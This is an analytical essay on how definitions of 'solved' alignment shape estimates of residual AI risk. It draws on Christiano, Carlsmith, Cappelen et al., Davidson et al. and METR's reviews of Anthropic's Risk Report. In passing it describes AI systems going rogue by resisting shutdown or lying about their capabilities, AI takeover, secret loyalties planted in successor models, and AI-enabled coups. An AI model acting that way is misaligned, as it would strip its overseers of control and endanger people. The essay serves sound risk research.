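# What "solving technical alignment" means in estimates of the AI risk that remains

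## What "solved" can mean and how a remaining risk is calculated

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend for them. Much of the worry about advanced AI is that this work could fail and that AI systems that don't share human aims could gain control of the world against human wishes, which is called AI takeover. But AI could also lead to catastrophe without a takeover. For example, a ruler could use obedient AI to stage a coup, or rival states could fight a war with weapons that AI designed. Some published estimates of AI risk therefore give, or let readers calculate, the residual risk, which is the probability of an AI-related catastrophe assuming that technical alignment has been solved.

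Authors differ on what counts as a catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Disempowerment means that humans permanently lose control over their future, whether or not they survive.

Estimates of residual risk also differ, less visibly, because forecasters mean different things by "solved". Suppose two forecasters agree about every danger, including how often leaders attempt coups, how stable deterrence is, and how fast AI improves, yet one puts the residual risk at 5% and the other at 30%. Their definitions may account for the whole gap. The first has in mind a cheap method that every developer uses and that makes AI refuse to take part in atrocities, while the second is thinking of one that makes a single company's present model follow orders. Every residual-risk figure depends on assumptions about what the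 AI is aligned to, what the method costs, who uses it, and how long it keeps working, but forecasters often leave these assumptions unstated.

### Aligned to what

The best-known narrow definition of alignment comes from Paul Christiano, who once ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Christiano (2018) called an AI aligned with an operator, H, when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". This is called intent alignment, and it applies whatever the operator wants. Christiano used the same name and definition in an interview with Filan (2021).

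The definition covers motives and leaves out competence. An assistant who is trying to get what their employer wants is aligned even if they buy apples when the employer prefers oranges, or fail to foresee a harmful side effect. Christiano chose this narrow sense to separate the problem of getting an AI to try to do the right thing from the problem of working out which thing is right. In a risk estimate that uses this definition, the risk that remains after alignment is solved therefore includes honest mistakes by well-meaning AI, even very large ones.

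Value alignment is the wider target, in which a system pursues what is good, or what people would want after careful reflection, and not just what its operator asks for. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, by the philosopher Carlsmith, describes a demanding version called "complete alignment", in which superintelligent systems fully share the values that people would endorse after such reflection. Carlsmith's own definition of a solution is less demanding.

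Intent alignment and value alignment lead to different behavior when the operator wants something terrible. If a president orders an AI-run army to surround parliament, an intent-aligned army obeys and a value-aligned one refuses. Carlsmith gives a similar example, in which an AI general invades another country because a dictator wants the territory. In his view, the general has not necessarily "gone rogue", since the dictator intended the invasion, but it would go rogue if it ignored the dictator's instructions or refused to hand the army back.

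The case matters because dictators usually lack enough obedience. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and a broad workforce, which spreads power through society. AI systems loyal to a single person would remove that dependence. A general strike, for example, achieves little if AI can do the strikers' jobs. On this argument, solving alignment in the intent sense prevents one catastrophe but provides the obedience needed for another. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* argues, in probability notation, that existential risk is far greater given intent-aligned AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) than given AGI aligned with democratically determined values. It adds that solving intent alignment first may even raise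 total existential risk.

Value alignment leaves a risk of its own. A commenter under *AI-enabled coups* objected that nobody could reverse it if the chosen values turned out badly. The same commenter expected a powerful enough value-aligned system to start by taking over, because many people will always disagree with its values. Christiano described a related fear to Filan, that a world with AI and a world without it might settle on different views of what is good, with no one outside the process to notice the error. A forecaster can exclude these worries by counting a system as value-aligned only if the future it brings about is actually good, but the remaining risk is then zero by definition and the estimate is uninformative.

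The distinction also affects how to interpret reports of progress. *Alignment will happen by default*, a November 2025 post, argues from experience with large language models that intent alignment "is basically happening". If the post is right, the relevant remaining risk is the one estimated for obedient AI. It would be a mistake to combine the post's optimism with a low remaining risk estimated for value-aligned AI.

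### Cost, use and duration

The alignment tax is the extra cost, delay or lost capability that a developer accepts to make a system aligned. EA Forum's *Alignment tax* defines it relative to the cost of building unaligned AI and credits Christiano with two broad responses. The first is to get developers to accept the tax, by persuading them individually or helping groups of them coordinate. The second is to reduce the tax through methods that are easier to align.

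Delay may be the largest part of the alignment tax. Krueger (2023), in *Sociotechnical AI safety*, compares the weeks that an organisation now takes to discuss its results and decide with the milliseconds that an AI would need if people let it carry on. A developer who keeps humans in the loop adds that delay at every step. Krueger nevertheless dislikes the word "tax", because it suggests that a developer can pay and then own an aligned system, when many of the real trade-offs concern assurance, that is, knowing that a system is safe. This matters for the word "solved" because a developer might have a method that works but be unable to show it, or have one that fails but believe it works. Forecasts that assume a solution seldom specify whether anybody knows that it works.

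Adoption is the share of developers able to build dangerous systems who apply the solution, and it depends heavily on the tax. Carlsmith distinguishes two levels of low tax. At the first, a careful developer can keep pace with even extremely incautious ones. At the second, the tax is only low enough to prevent a loss of control given the rivals that developers actually face. Someone who assumes the first level can assume near-universal adoption with little further argument, but someone who assumes only that a method exists still has to estimate how many developers will use it.

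Adoption may be incomplete, partly because safety from extinction is, as Krueger notes, a common good. A developer who could earn a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would keep the money but share the risk with the whole world. Partial progress on alignment can make this worse. Developers have little reason to deploy a badly aligned system, because it isn't useful, but a somewhat better aligned one does valuable work, which gives them a reason to deploy it while it is still untrustworthy. Krueger calls this stage the "ditch of danger".

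Full adoption of intent alignment would not remove the risk either. Herd (2024), in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, describes a world in which the technical problem is solved and AGI systems follow their owners' orders. The more owners there are, the greater the chance that one of them tells a system to hide, improve itself and attack first. A commenter replied that the argument undermines itself, because if the first to attack wins, the first well-meaning owner could use the same advantage to stop anyone else from building such systems. Herd agreed that the capability is the same, but expected decent people to hold back from bloody or risky action for longer than vicious ones. Herd also thought that a few systems controlled by a few governments might be survivable for a while, as the world has so far survived nine nuclear powers, and later judged that the first groups with AGI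 would probably try to block the rest.

None of this gives a probability, but it does show that adoption affects two dangers differently. Wider use of the solution lowers the risk of takeover by misaligned AI, while wider ownership of obedient AI can raise the risk from the people who own it. Restricting ownership isn't clearly safer, though. Krueger asks what would happen if everybody woke up a thousand times smarter tomorrow, or if only Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, woke up a million times smarter. The first case resembles AI that serves its users, which might end in something like anarchy, and the second resembles AI that serves its developer, an extreme concentration of power.

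Finally, durability is whether the solution keeps working for later, more capable systems, including those that AI builds. Intent alignment does not guarantee it. Christiano writes that an aligned assistant can still fail by building an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Carlsmith does not require a solution to provide permanent safety, or even safety for the first few decades after superintelligence. One developer could have a safe superintelligence while a rogue system from elsewhere was already loose.

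Durable alignment is also good only if the goals it preserves are good. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar imagine a project leader who orders AI systems to build a secret loyalty to that leader into the next generation, which passes it on to its successors until the military relies on them. Every generation does what its operator wanted. A forecaster who assumes durable intent alignment therefore removes the risk of drift, but also makes whoever controls the AI systems much harder to remove from power.

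### From a definition to a number

Once "solved" has a definition, the basic formula is short:

residual risk = P(catastrophe and alignment solved) / P(alignment solved)

P stands for probability. The denominator is the share of possible futures in which someone solves alignment, and the numerator is the share in which someone solves it and a catastrophe happens anyway. As an invented example, suppose that 60 of 100 possible futures contain a solution and 9 of those 60 end in catastrophe. The residual risk is 9/60, or 15%. In conversation, this is easy to confuse with the 9% (9 of all 100 futures) that catastrophes after a solution add to the total risk.

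A similar confusion nearly arose when Christiano told Filan that a failure to align AI makes the future perhaps 10% or 20% worse in expectation. Filan asked whether this figure assumed that the failure happens. It did not, and Christiano said the loss would be close to 100% if alignment failed as badly as possible. Both figures express the same belief, but the second is about five to ten times the first because it assumes that the failure happens, while the first is weighted by the probability of failure. Neither figure is a residual risk, since neither describes the futures in which alignment succeeds.

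The headline risk estimate also depends on which catastrophes a forecaster attributes to AI. Christiano expects AI to speed up events so much that changes which once took centuries fit into a few years. If a nuclear war broke out in that period, outside observers might blame AI, but to the AI systems involved it would be one coordination failure among many after what felt like generations of change. Christiano compared blaming AI to blaming the industrial revolution for nuclear war, and thought that attribution reasonable. A forecaster who counts such wars as AI risk will report a larger remaining risk than one who does not, even if both expect the same wars.

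Published figures rarely supply both lines of the formula. What authors more often give is a probability of AI takeover and a probability of catastrophe from all AI-related causes. Subtraction then allows a substitute:

P(catastrophe without takeover) / P(no takeover)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 futures end in takeover, that every takeover counts as a catastrophe, and that 10 further futures end in some other AI-related catastrophe. The substitute is then 10 of the 80 futures without a takeover, or 12.5%. Any such figure is derived by the person doing the arithmetic and was never stated by the author.

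"No takeover" is a much wider condition than "alignment solved". It includes futures in which misaligned AI never got a good opportunity to take over, AI stayed too weak to do so, or nobody built the dangerous kind. Carlsmith classifies some of these cases as avoiding the problem (no superintelligent agents exist) or handling it (they exist, but people can safely use them only for limited tasks or under tight restrictions) rather than solving it. In the invented example, 50 of the 80 futures without takeover might contain a solution. The true residual risk would then be 20% if all ten of the other catastrophes fell among those 50 and zero if they all fell among the other 30, but the substitute would be 12.5% in both cases.

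The substitute also wrongly excludes takeovers that happen after a solution exists, because it looks only at futures without takeover. Such a takeover can happen because a rival developer ignored the method or because the method stopped working on a later system. If 5 of the 20 takeovers are of this kind, 55 futures contain a solution, and the range of possible answers moves up, as the derived figures below show.

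| Where the ten other catastrophes fall | No takeover follows a solution | Five takeovers follow a solution |
|---|---|---|
| All in futures with a solution | 20% | 27% |
| All in futures without one | 0% | 9% |

An author could truthfully have published the same two numbers, 20% for takeover and 30% for catastrophe overall, in all four cells. The substitute can be too high or too low. Futures without powerful AI contain few AI catastrophes, which lowers it. Futures in which people barely contained a misaligned system may be violent and chaotic, which would raise it. Omitting late takeovers also lowers it, especially for an author who expects low adoption or poor durability.

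### Conditioning and intervening

Even an exact figure for the residual risk may not answer the reader's question. The risk can be calculated by conditioning, which means considering only the worlds in which alignment gets solved, or by intervening, which means taking the world as it is and changing only that one fact. The two results can be very different.

In an invented example with 1,000 possible worlds, half are competent. They solve alignment 80% of the time and, once they have, face a 10% risk of catastrophe from human causes. The other half solve it 20% of the time and then face a 50% risk. So 400 competent worlds solve alignment and 40 of those have a catastrophe, while 100 of the less competent worlds solve it and 50 of those have one. Conditioning on success therefore gives 90 catastrophes in 500 worlds, or 18%. If every world were given the solution instead, there would be 50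 catastrophes in the competent half and 250 in the other half, which makes 300 in 1,000, or 30%.

The risk in each world is the same in both calculations. The conditional figure is lower because success is evidence of competence. Competent worlds make up half of all worlds but four fifths of those that solve alignment, and the competence that solved alignment also limits human conflict.

This problem is familiar in statistics. *Epidemiology, genetic epidemiology and Mendelian randomisation* gives the example of stained fingers, which predict lung cancer because they are a sign of smoking, although cleaning them does not reduce the risk. The review uses notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among cases where X happens to equal x, and P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y when someone sets X to x. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*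 gives a political example with two candidates. The chance of a nuclear attack on the United States is 2/7 whichever candidate an intervention puts in office, but the chances differ when one conditions on who actually wins. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, the blogger Dynomight argues that, in general, conditional probabilities are no better a guide to causes than correlations are.

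Both formulas above give conditional probabilities, because each is a ratio of an author's probabilities for how the world may turn out. They suit a person who has just learned that someone solved alignment and wants to know how worried to remain. A funder deciding whether to pay for alignment research needs to know the risk that would remain if alignment were solved in worlds where it otherwise would not be. In the invented example, there are 500 such worlds, and 400 of them are less competent. If research solved alignment in all 500, catastrophes would still occur in 210 of them, or 42%. An estimate of this kind must also specify what the intervention provides, because giving every world a method is a smaller change than also ensuring that all its developers use it.

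The size of the gap depends on how closely success and competence go together. Dickens (2026), in *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose*, argues that a civilisation on course to solve alignment deliberately would look something like the Apollo programme, and that ours does not. By Dickens's account, AI capabilities get more than 100 times as much investment as safety, and if we solve alignment anyway, it will be because we got lucky. If success were pure luck, there would be no gap: if both halves of the invented worlds solved alignment half the time, conditioning would give 30%, the same as intervening. But Dickens allows an exception for the case in which people start to take the problem dramatically more seriously. Worlds that make such a change would be over-represented among the successes, and they are probably better at avoiding wars and coups too, so success and competence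 would again be correlated.

The gap can also run the other way. A single, tightly guarded national project might have the time to get alignment right and also give its leader the best opportunity to seize power. Conditioning on success would then select the worlds most exposed to a coup. In the discussion under *AI-enabled coups*, one participant argued that a successful coup would be evidence of working alignment, since the AI systems had taken over a country and then handed power back to the person who gave the order. Another answered that misaligned systems might find a human figurehead useful for a time. If the first participant is right, coups and solved alignment will tend to occur together. Part of that link is causal, because a coup leader needs obedient AI, and that part would remain under an intervention that solved alignment. Only the part that comes from a shared cause, such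 as the guarded project, would disappear.

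## Joe Carlsmith's definition of a solution and his estimate of power-seeking risk

Joe Carlsmith has published a detailed definition of solving alignment and a numerical estimate of AI risk. He made the estimate in 2021, when he worked at the funder Open Philanthropy, and set out the definition in notes in 2024 and in a revised essay in February 2025. The two can't be combined to estimate the risk that would remain if alignment were solved. The essay attaches no probability to its definition, and the 2021 estimate depends on how much harder it is to build aligned AI than misaligned AI, not on whether anyone has solved alignment.

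### Avoiding, handling and solving

Carlsmith builds the definition from two goals, safety and access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, and pursuing those benefits is what puts safety at risk. He uses "safety" to mean only avoiding a "loss of control". Superintelligent AI is AI that is vastly better than human experts at almost any cognitive task.

Carlsmith says an AI system has "gone rogue" when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for instance by resisting shutdown or lying about what it can do. He considers control lost once rogue systems are the dominant actors on the planet. This could happen without a common plan, much as humans became the dominant species without any one group organising it. Many systems with different aims could go rogue separately and keep fighting one another, and humans could still lose all their power to them.

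A loss of control counts as failure on the alignment problem. There are three ways not to fail:

| Outcome without loss of control | Do superintelligent agents exist? | Can people safely use their main abilities? |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the problem | No | Does not arise |
| Handling the problem | Yes | No, or only for a few tasks or under severe restrictions |
| Solving the problem | Yes | Yes |

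People who avoid or handle the problem may still get the benefits in other ways, such as through narrow AI, large numbers of fast agents that are only somewhat better than humans, or emulations of human brains. Carlsmith would give up some benefits if safety required it. He counts the present as avoiding the problem, because nobody has yet built superintelligent agents.

"Access" is a weak requirement, because people have access to a benefit if they could get it by directing their AI systems to provide it, even if they never do. The condition still holds if superintelligent AI could cure cancer but nobody asks it to, or if a totalitarian regime has the AI and uses it mainly for bad ends. When a reader of the 2024 notes asked whether misuse on that scale would mean that alignment had not been solved, Carlsmith answered that he had chosen the word "access" to cover such cases. On this definition,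 a permanent dictatorship with obedient superintelligence is therefore a possible outcome of solved alignment and belongs in the residual risk.

### What the definition leaves open

Carlsmith's definition is close to intent alignment on what the AI is aligned to, one of the four questions that any definition has to settle. But he defines success by the AI's behaviour, whatever its motives. A system that would like to disobey, but doesn't because its operators have limited its options, can count as a solution if people can safely get its best work out of it. One commenter wanted to rule out solutions that depend on far harsher control than we would accept for human beings. Carlsmith conceded that "solved" is an odd word for a situation in which AI systems resemble prisoners who would kill their keepers at the first decent opportunity, and wondered whether he should talk about solving the existential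 risk from power-seeking AI instead. His definition also doesn't cover harm from human malice, as in the case of the dictator's AI general.

The definition sets only a loose limit on the alignment tax. Carlsmith separates the tax on creating a safe system from the tax on using it, and thinks the tax on use is more likely to undermine a solution. If safety made a system run a thousand times slower, people would hardly have access to its benefits. A method that took years longer to develop could still qualify, as long as nobody else's AI caused a loss of control in the meantime.

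Carlsmith's definition requires very little adoption, because one developer is enough, even one with only a small share of the world's power. It also requires only limited durability. The solution has to work for a system that barely qualifies as superintelligent, but nobody has to know how to extend it to the most capable systems that physics allows. Carlsmith does require that the AI be willing to help design the next generation safely, or to warn people that it can't. Whether the safety lasts then depends on whether people ask for that help, act on the answer, and have enough time to do so.

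The risk that remains under this definition therefore includes coups, wars and dictatorships, as well as takeover by a rival's AI soon after the problem is solved. Carlsmith writes that solving the problem in his sense is "very much not enough" to prevent loss of control later, and he values it mainly because it would give people superintelligent help with everything else.

A commenter on the notes described a world that grants AI systems legal rights, after which they gradually and lawfully acquire most of the wealth and political power, while humans survive and prosper. Carlsmith replied that he would call this a takeover if AI systems not descended from humans ended up with most of the power, and a bad one if their alien goals made the future nearly worthless, however cooperative the path. He added that the exchange was moving him towards counting only uncooperative takeovers. In the essay,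 he no longer counts a voluntary transfer of power, without manipulation or coercion, as a loss of control, even when the result is bad. A forecaster who expects humanity to hand power peacefully to AI with poor values would therefore have to move that future from failed alignment, where Carlsmith's reply would put it, to residual risk, even if the forecast stayed the same.

The 2024 notes argued that solving alignment does not require aiming an AI at people's "values on reflection", which are roughly what they would value after ideal deliberation. It might be enough to have an honest oracle, an AI that truthfully answers questions such as whether you would regret a decision, or what ten copies of you would conclude after a long debate. On this view, the answers to all such questions are more or less everything there is to know about your values on reflection, and you must still choose which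 of the imagined deliberations to trust. A commenter objected that this is itself a theory in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and what could make them true. The commenter argued that if the theory were right, it would be a sophisticated philosophical achievement of the kind the notes called unnecessary, and if it were wrong, humanity would have staked its future on it. The commenter also doubted the notes' comparison with ordinary life, in which people get along without any theory of their deeper values, because ordinary life seldom exposes people to changes as drastic as those superintelligence could bring.

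He does not appear to have answered this comment directly, and the revised essay does not use the oracle argument. In it, he argues that an AI need not share human values completely if people can limit its options, give it firm prohibitions such as a rule against lying, and keep the ability to correct it or shut it down. This makes the definition less dependent on metaethics, since no theory of the good is needed to tell whether rogue AI rules the world. But the objection still applies to the period after a solution. Somebody will have to decide what to ask of a well-behaved superintelligence and how far to defer to its judgment, and a serious mistake about values at that point would be a catastrophe even though alignment had been solved. He also concedes that the line between persuasion and manipulation is sometimes unclear, and that some unclear cases could have existential stakes.

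### Low risk without a solution

A low risk today is weak evidence about whether anyone is close to a solution, as recent evidence about existing models shows. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the danger from the company's own models, which include Claude. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the report covers the period to 15 July 2026 and rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February.

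Anthropic gives several reasons for this rating. It considers the models unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed, and considers severe and pervasive misalignment very unlikely. It also expects its safeguards, which include monitoring models and confining them to restricted environments, to prevent most of the catastrophic harm that misaligned models might otherwise cause.

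Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of alignment training or safeguards. They judged Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that the public version leaves out made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

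In Carlsmith's categories, the low risk is a case of avoiding the problem, because the reviewers credited limited capabilities. If they had credited alignment training, it would have been a small-scale version of solving the problem, because people would be getting useful work from AI that did not try to seize power. If they had credited the safeguards, it would have resembled handling the problem, in which restrictions contain systems that people can't fully trust. Strictly, all of today's models fall under avoiding, since none is superintelligent, but these reasons for low risk differ in how long they can be expected to hold. Limited capabilities by definition can't keep a stronger model safe, but better alignment training might carry over to it.

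This reason may not hold for long. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which followed in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic also acknowledges, as a limitation of its misalignment argument, that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models get larger.

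The October review is modest evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues call it relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Still, if they are right, the present low risk is a poor guide to the risk that would remain if alignment were solved. That residual risk concerns futures in which powerful AI works as intended, whereas the July models were reassuring chiefly because they were not that powerful.

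### Six premises and their product

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) divided one route to existential catastrophe into six premises. They concern what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer great power, such as scientific research or military strategy; they make and carry out plans; and they understand what gaining power over people would allow them to do. A system could meet this definition without being superintelligent, because it would need to excel at only a few important tasks.

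Each probability in the table assumes that all the premises above it are true. The running product in the last column is derived.

| Premise, for the period to 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
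| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, for example over $1 trillion in total | 65% | 14% |
| This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5% and called it "highly-unstable". In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he didn't say which premises had changed, and several different changes would fit. Treating the first two premises, about how soon powerful AI will arrive and how much people will want it, as certain raises the total to 9.9% if the rest stay the same. Raising only the premise about the difficulty of alignment to about 78% gives 10%, but that would mean he had become much more pessimistic about alignment. We therefore can't conclude from the revision alone that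 he had come to think alignment was harder.

The estimate is also narrower than its title may suggest, because it covers only unintended power-seeking that results from flaws in a system's objectives. As with intent alignment, an AI's honest mistakes don't count as misalignment. An AI that runs an electrical grid may be misaligned if, during certain storms, it sends power to one town when it should supply two, but it isn't seeking power. The 5% excludes both kinds of failure, as well as any war or coup in which AI systems do what their designers intended.

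### The alignment tax inside the third premise

The premise about difficulty compares building a system that reliably avoids unintended power-seeking with building one that doesn't but still works well enough that people want to deploy it. The premise is true if the first is much harder. In other words, the premise is that the alignment tax is large, although its wording doesn't include that term. It can be true even if alignment is possible and some developers achieve it.

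Carlsmith calls a system "fully aligned" if no physically possible input would lead it to misbehave because of its objectives, and "practically aligned" if none of the inputs it actually receives would do so. The premise requires the safe option to meet only the practical standard, applied to power-seeking. Developers can therefore make some progress by controlling the inputs a system receives as well as its objectives. But practical alignment holds only for a given set of inputs, so a system that is safe in one job may be unsafe in another. Even full alignment applies only to the system in its current form. Carlsmith treats upgrades that change its behavior, and the alignment of any new systems it builds, as separate problems.

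The premise is comparative, so its truth doesn't settle whether alignment is solved. Suppose a careful laboratory spends five extra years on a safe superintelligence and succeeds. By the 2025 definition it has solved the problem, provided that nobody has lost control by then. The premise may still be true, because a reckless rival can build an attractive but misaligned system in a fraction of the time. That system may then take over. Part of the 5% could therefore come from futures in which somebody solves alignment, and that part would count towards the residual risk.

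The premise can also be false without a solution. Suppose nobody can make a safe APS system, but every misaligned one misbehaves so plainly in testing that no customer wants it. Building an attractive misaligned system would then be about as hard as building an aligned one, so the premise would be false. Carlsmith notes that a failure to make AI behave as intended is in many cases also a barrier to its usefulness. If that barrier were always high enough, commercial caution alone would prevent a good deal of power-seeking.

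### What remains if alignment is cheap

If the premise is false, the calculation counts no power-seeking risk, because the total includes only futures in which all six premises hold. The total is therefore proportional to the probability that safe systems are much harder to build. Each 10 percentage points of that probability add about 1.3 points to the derived total, which is 2.6% at 20% and 12.8% at 100%.

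That zero comes from multiplying the argument's steps and is not a forecast. Safe systems might be only moderately harder to build, but still hard enough that a few developers in a hurry skip the extra work. The premise that safe systems are *much* harder to build would then be false, but some misaligned systems would still go into use.

Carlsmith does not estimate the rest of the residual risk. The table implies that 31% of futures have feasible APS systems and strong incentives to use them, but no large gap in difficulty between safe and unsafe ones. These futures are the most like a world with an alignment method that is easy to apply, and they are more common than the 21% in which the gap is large. Carlsmith gives no estimate for coups, wars or other AI-related catastrophes in them. He says at the outset that there are many other ways to worry about AI, including about existential catastrophe.

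The omitted risk could easily matter. If existential catastrophes of other kinds happened in 10% of those futures (an invented figure), they would add about 3 percentage points to the total risk. If they happened in roughly 16%, they would add as much as the 5.1% from power-seeking. A reader who believes that alignment will be easy therefore can't conclude from this estimate alone that the overall risk is low, because that also requires a view about human conflict.

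In the opening parts of the work, Carlsmith comes closest to such a view in a footnote. The researcher Andrew Critch had argued that people should look beyond aligning one AI with one person and concentrate on the interactions among many humans and many AI systems. Carlsmith disagreed, and wrote that if people solved the one-to-one problem he would feel "*substantially* better about the situation". This suggests he thought the risk would be much lower with a solution than without one. But "substantially better" could mean a remaining risk of 1% or, for someone who began more worried, 10%. The remark is also about aligning one AI with one person, which is a different condition from the third premise being false and from his later definition of a solution.

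## Models that count aligned AI as survival

Carlsmith's six premises describe one route to catastrophe. Some other estimates instead list the ways humanity could survive AI and treat catastrophe as the outcome if all of them fail. If aligned AI is on that list, the risk that remains after alignment is solved is zero, whatever probabilities the estimate uses.

### Four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) begins with an argument that has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful (able to threaten humanity's survival), and if they do, they will destroy humanity. The paper describes two main ways each premise could be false. The first is false if scientific barriers stop AI from becoming that powerful (a "technical plateau") or if humanity bans the research (a "cultural plateau"). The second is false if powerful systems' goals keep them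 from destroying humanity ("alignment") or if people can reliably detect and disable the systems that aim to destroy it ("oversight").

AI destroys humanity only if all four safeguards fail, so the model multiplies their chances of failure:

P(doom) = (1 − T) × (1 − C) × (1 − A) × (1 − O)

T, C, A and O are the chances that technical barriers, a ban, aligned goals and oversight work, each on the assumption that the safeguards before it have failed. A is therefore the chance of alignment in a world where powerful AI exists and no ban has held. The paper tries the formula on five imaginary people:

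| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist and the pessimist differ by a factor of nine on each safeguard and 6,561 on the result. The paper gives a range of roughly 24% to 81% for someone who puts every chance between 5% and 25%. The 24% figure looks like a mistake, because four factors of 0.75 multiply to about 32%.

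The philosophers don't offer any of these as their own forecast. They reject the strong optimist's inputs and argue that a P(doom) of at least 5% is hard to avoid. Someone who is 80% confident that a plateau of either kind will save us must still accept a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep P(doom) under 5%, they must also be at least 75% confident that alignment or oversight will work.

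### What the model asks of alignment

The model sets a very low bar for what AI must be aligned to. Humanity can survive with what Cappelen and colleagues call "AI indifference", in which powerful systems lack the goal of destroying us, even as a means to something else. Such systems might care only about obscure mathematics, or leave for space. The paper even counts some AI takeovers as versions of alignment, such as one in which AI systems run the world government but otherwise let people flourish.

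That is possible because the paper's idea of doom covers extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so deep that humans can no longer make meaningful choices. It excludes cases where AI holds political power but leaves people considerable freedom in their personal lives. Many other forecasters would call that disempowerment and count it as a catastrophe. The alignment fan's 50% is therefore not a 50% chance of avoiding takeover, even before accounting for oversight.

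The model is far stricter about adoption and durability. Every system able to destroy humanity must either be harmless or fail to destroy humanity for some other reason, and this must remain true for a few thousand years. If failure were equally likely in each of 3,000 years, a 50% chance of lasting alignment would require an annual failure rate of about 1 in 4,300, and a 90% chance would require about 1 in 28,000. (Both rates are derived.) But the danger may be concentrated in the first decades, in which case the long horizon adds little risk.

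A solution that works only for a while could do harm. In one of the paper's scenarios, safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because no disaster happens, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. A forecaster who regarded the problem as solved in 2030 would count this as residual risk, but in the philosophers' model it is an ordinary failure of the safeguards.

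The philosophers give four reasons to doubt that alignment will save us:

- Companies will train AI workers to promote their own success, often at other people's expense.
- AI systems and humans will compete for scarce resources and over who controls the AI.
- Developers have no use for indifferent systems. If one flew off into space, the laboratories would build another that they could exploit.
- Current methods are weak, including reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards the answers that people prefer.

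The point about companies depends on how alignment is defined. Under intent alignment, an AI worker that faithfully serves its employer against everyone else counts as aligned, and the damage it does is part of the residual risk, but in this model the same worker is a reason to expect alignment to fail.

Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, objects that conflict need not end in destruction. Nation-states also favour some people over others and often clash, but we would want a concrete mechanism before concluding that they will destroy humanity. Svarc makes a similar point about the pursuit of power. A father needs some resources to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that he should always want more.

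In *Responses to Critics* (2025), Cappelen and colleagues accept that these considerations don't prove alignment will fail, and say that making success less likely is enough. They also point out that states deter one another because their power is comparable, whereas humans may have nothing that would deter a vastly stronger AI. They add that states do pose a serious risk of extinction-level catastrophe over thousands of years. This is a problem for their own model, because states with obedient AI would presumably still pose this risk, which is a reason to expect some catastrophes after alignment is solved.

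### Where the zero comes from

If A is 100%, the product is zero regardless of the other inputs. For the alignment fan, 36% of all futures contain powerful AI with harmless goals (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, derived), and none of them contributes to the 21.6%. The model defines these futures as ones that humanity survives, so this result does not show that aligned AI is safe.

How a user reads A determines whether the total leaves anything out. On a strict reading, A requires the AI's goals to actually prevent destruction, so a system that kills everyone on a terrorist's orders fails the test. Svarc reads "AI destroys humanity" broadly, to include any case in which developing powerful AI plays a non-trivial causal part, which would include a war of extinction fought with AI-designed weapons. On this reading the total omits no such disaster, but A is the chance that both the politics and the engineering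 go well, which could be much lower than the chance that researchers solve technical alignment.

A user might instead take A to be only the chance of a technical solution. The calculation still sets the residual risk to zero, but the total then leaves out misuse of aligned AI. The paper doesn't make clear which reading is right. It names misuse by terrorists as one of the two most salient routes to destruction, and it defines a technical plateau in a way that rules this out. But according to a footnote, some misuse can count as destruction by a cause other than AI, and the pages on alignment are almost entirely about the goals of AI systems.

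The looser reading seems more natural for someone asked to put a number on "alignment", but it can lead to a large error. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of the futures with aligned AI end in an existential catastrophe caused by humans. The pessimist's total risk then rises only slightly, from 65.6% to 66.4%, while the alignment fan's rises from 21.6% to 25.2%. The strong optimist's rises tenfold, from 0.01% to 0.1%, so counting aligned AI as survival makes the largest relative difference for people who expect AI to go well.

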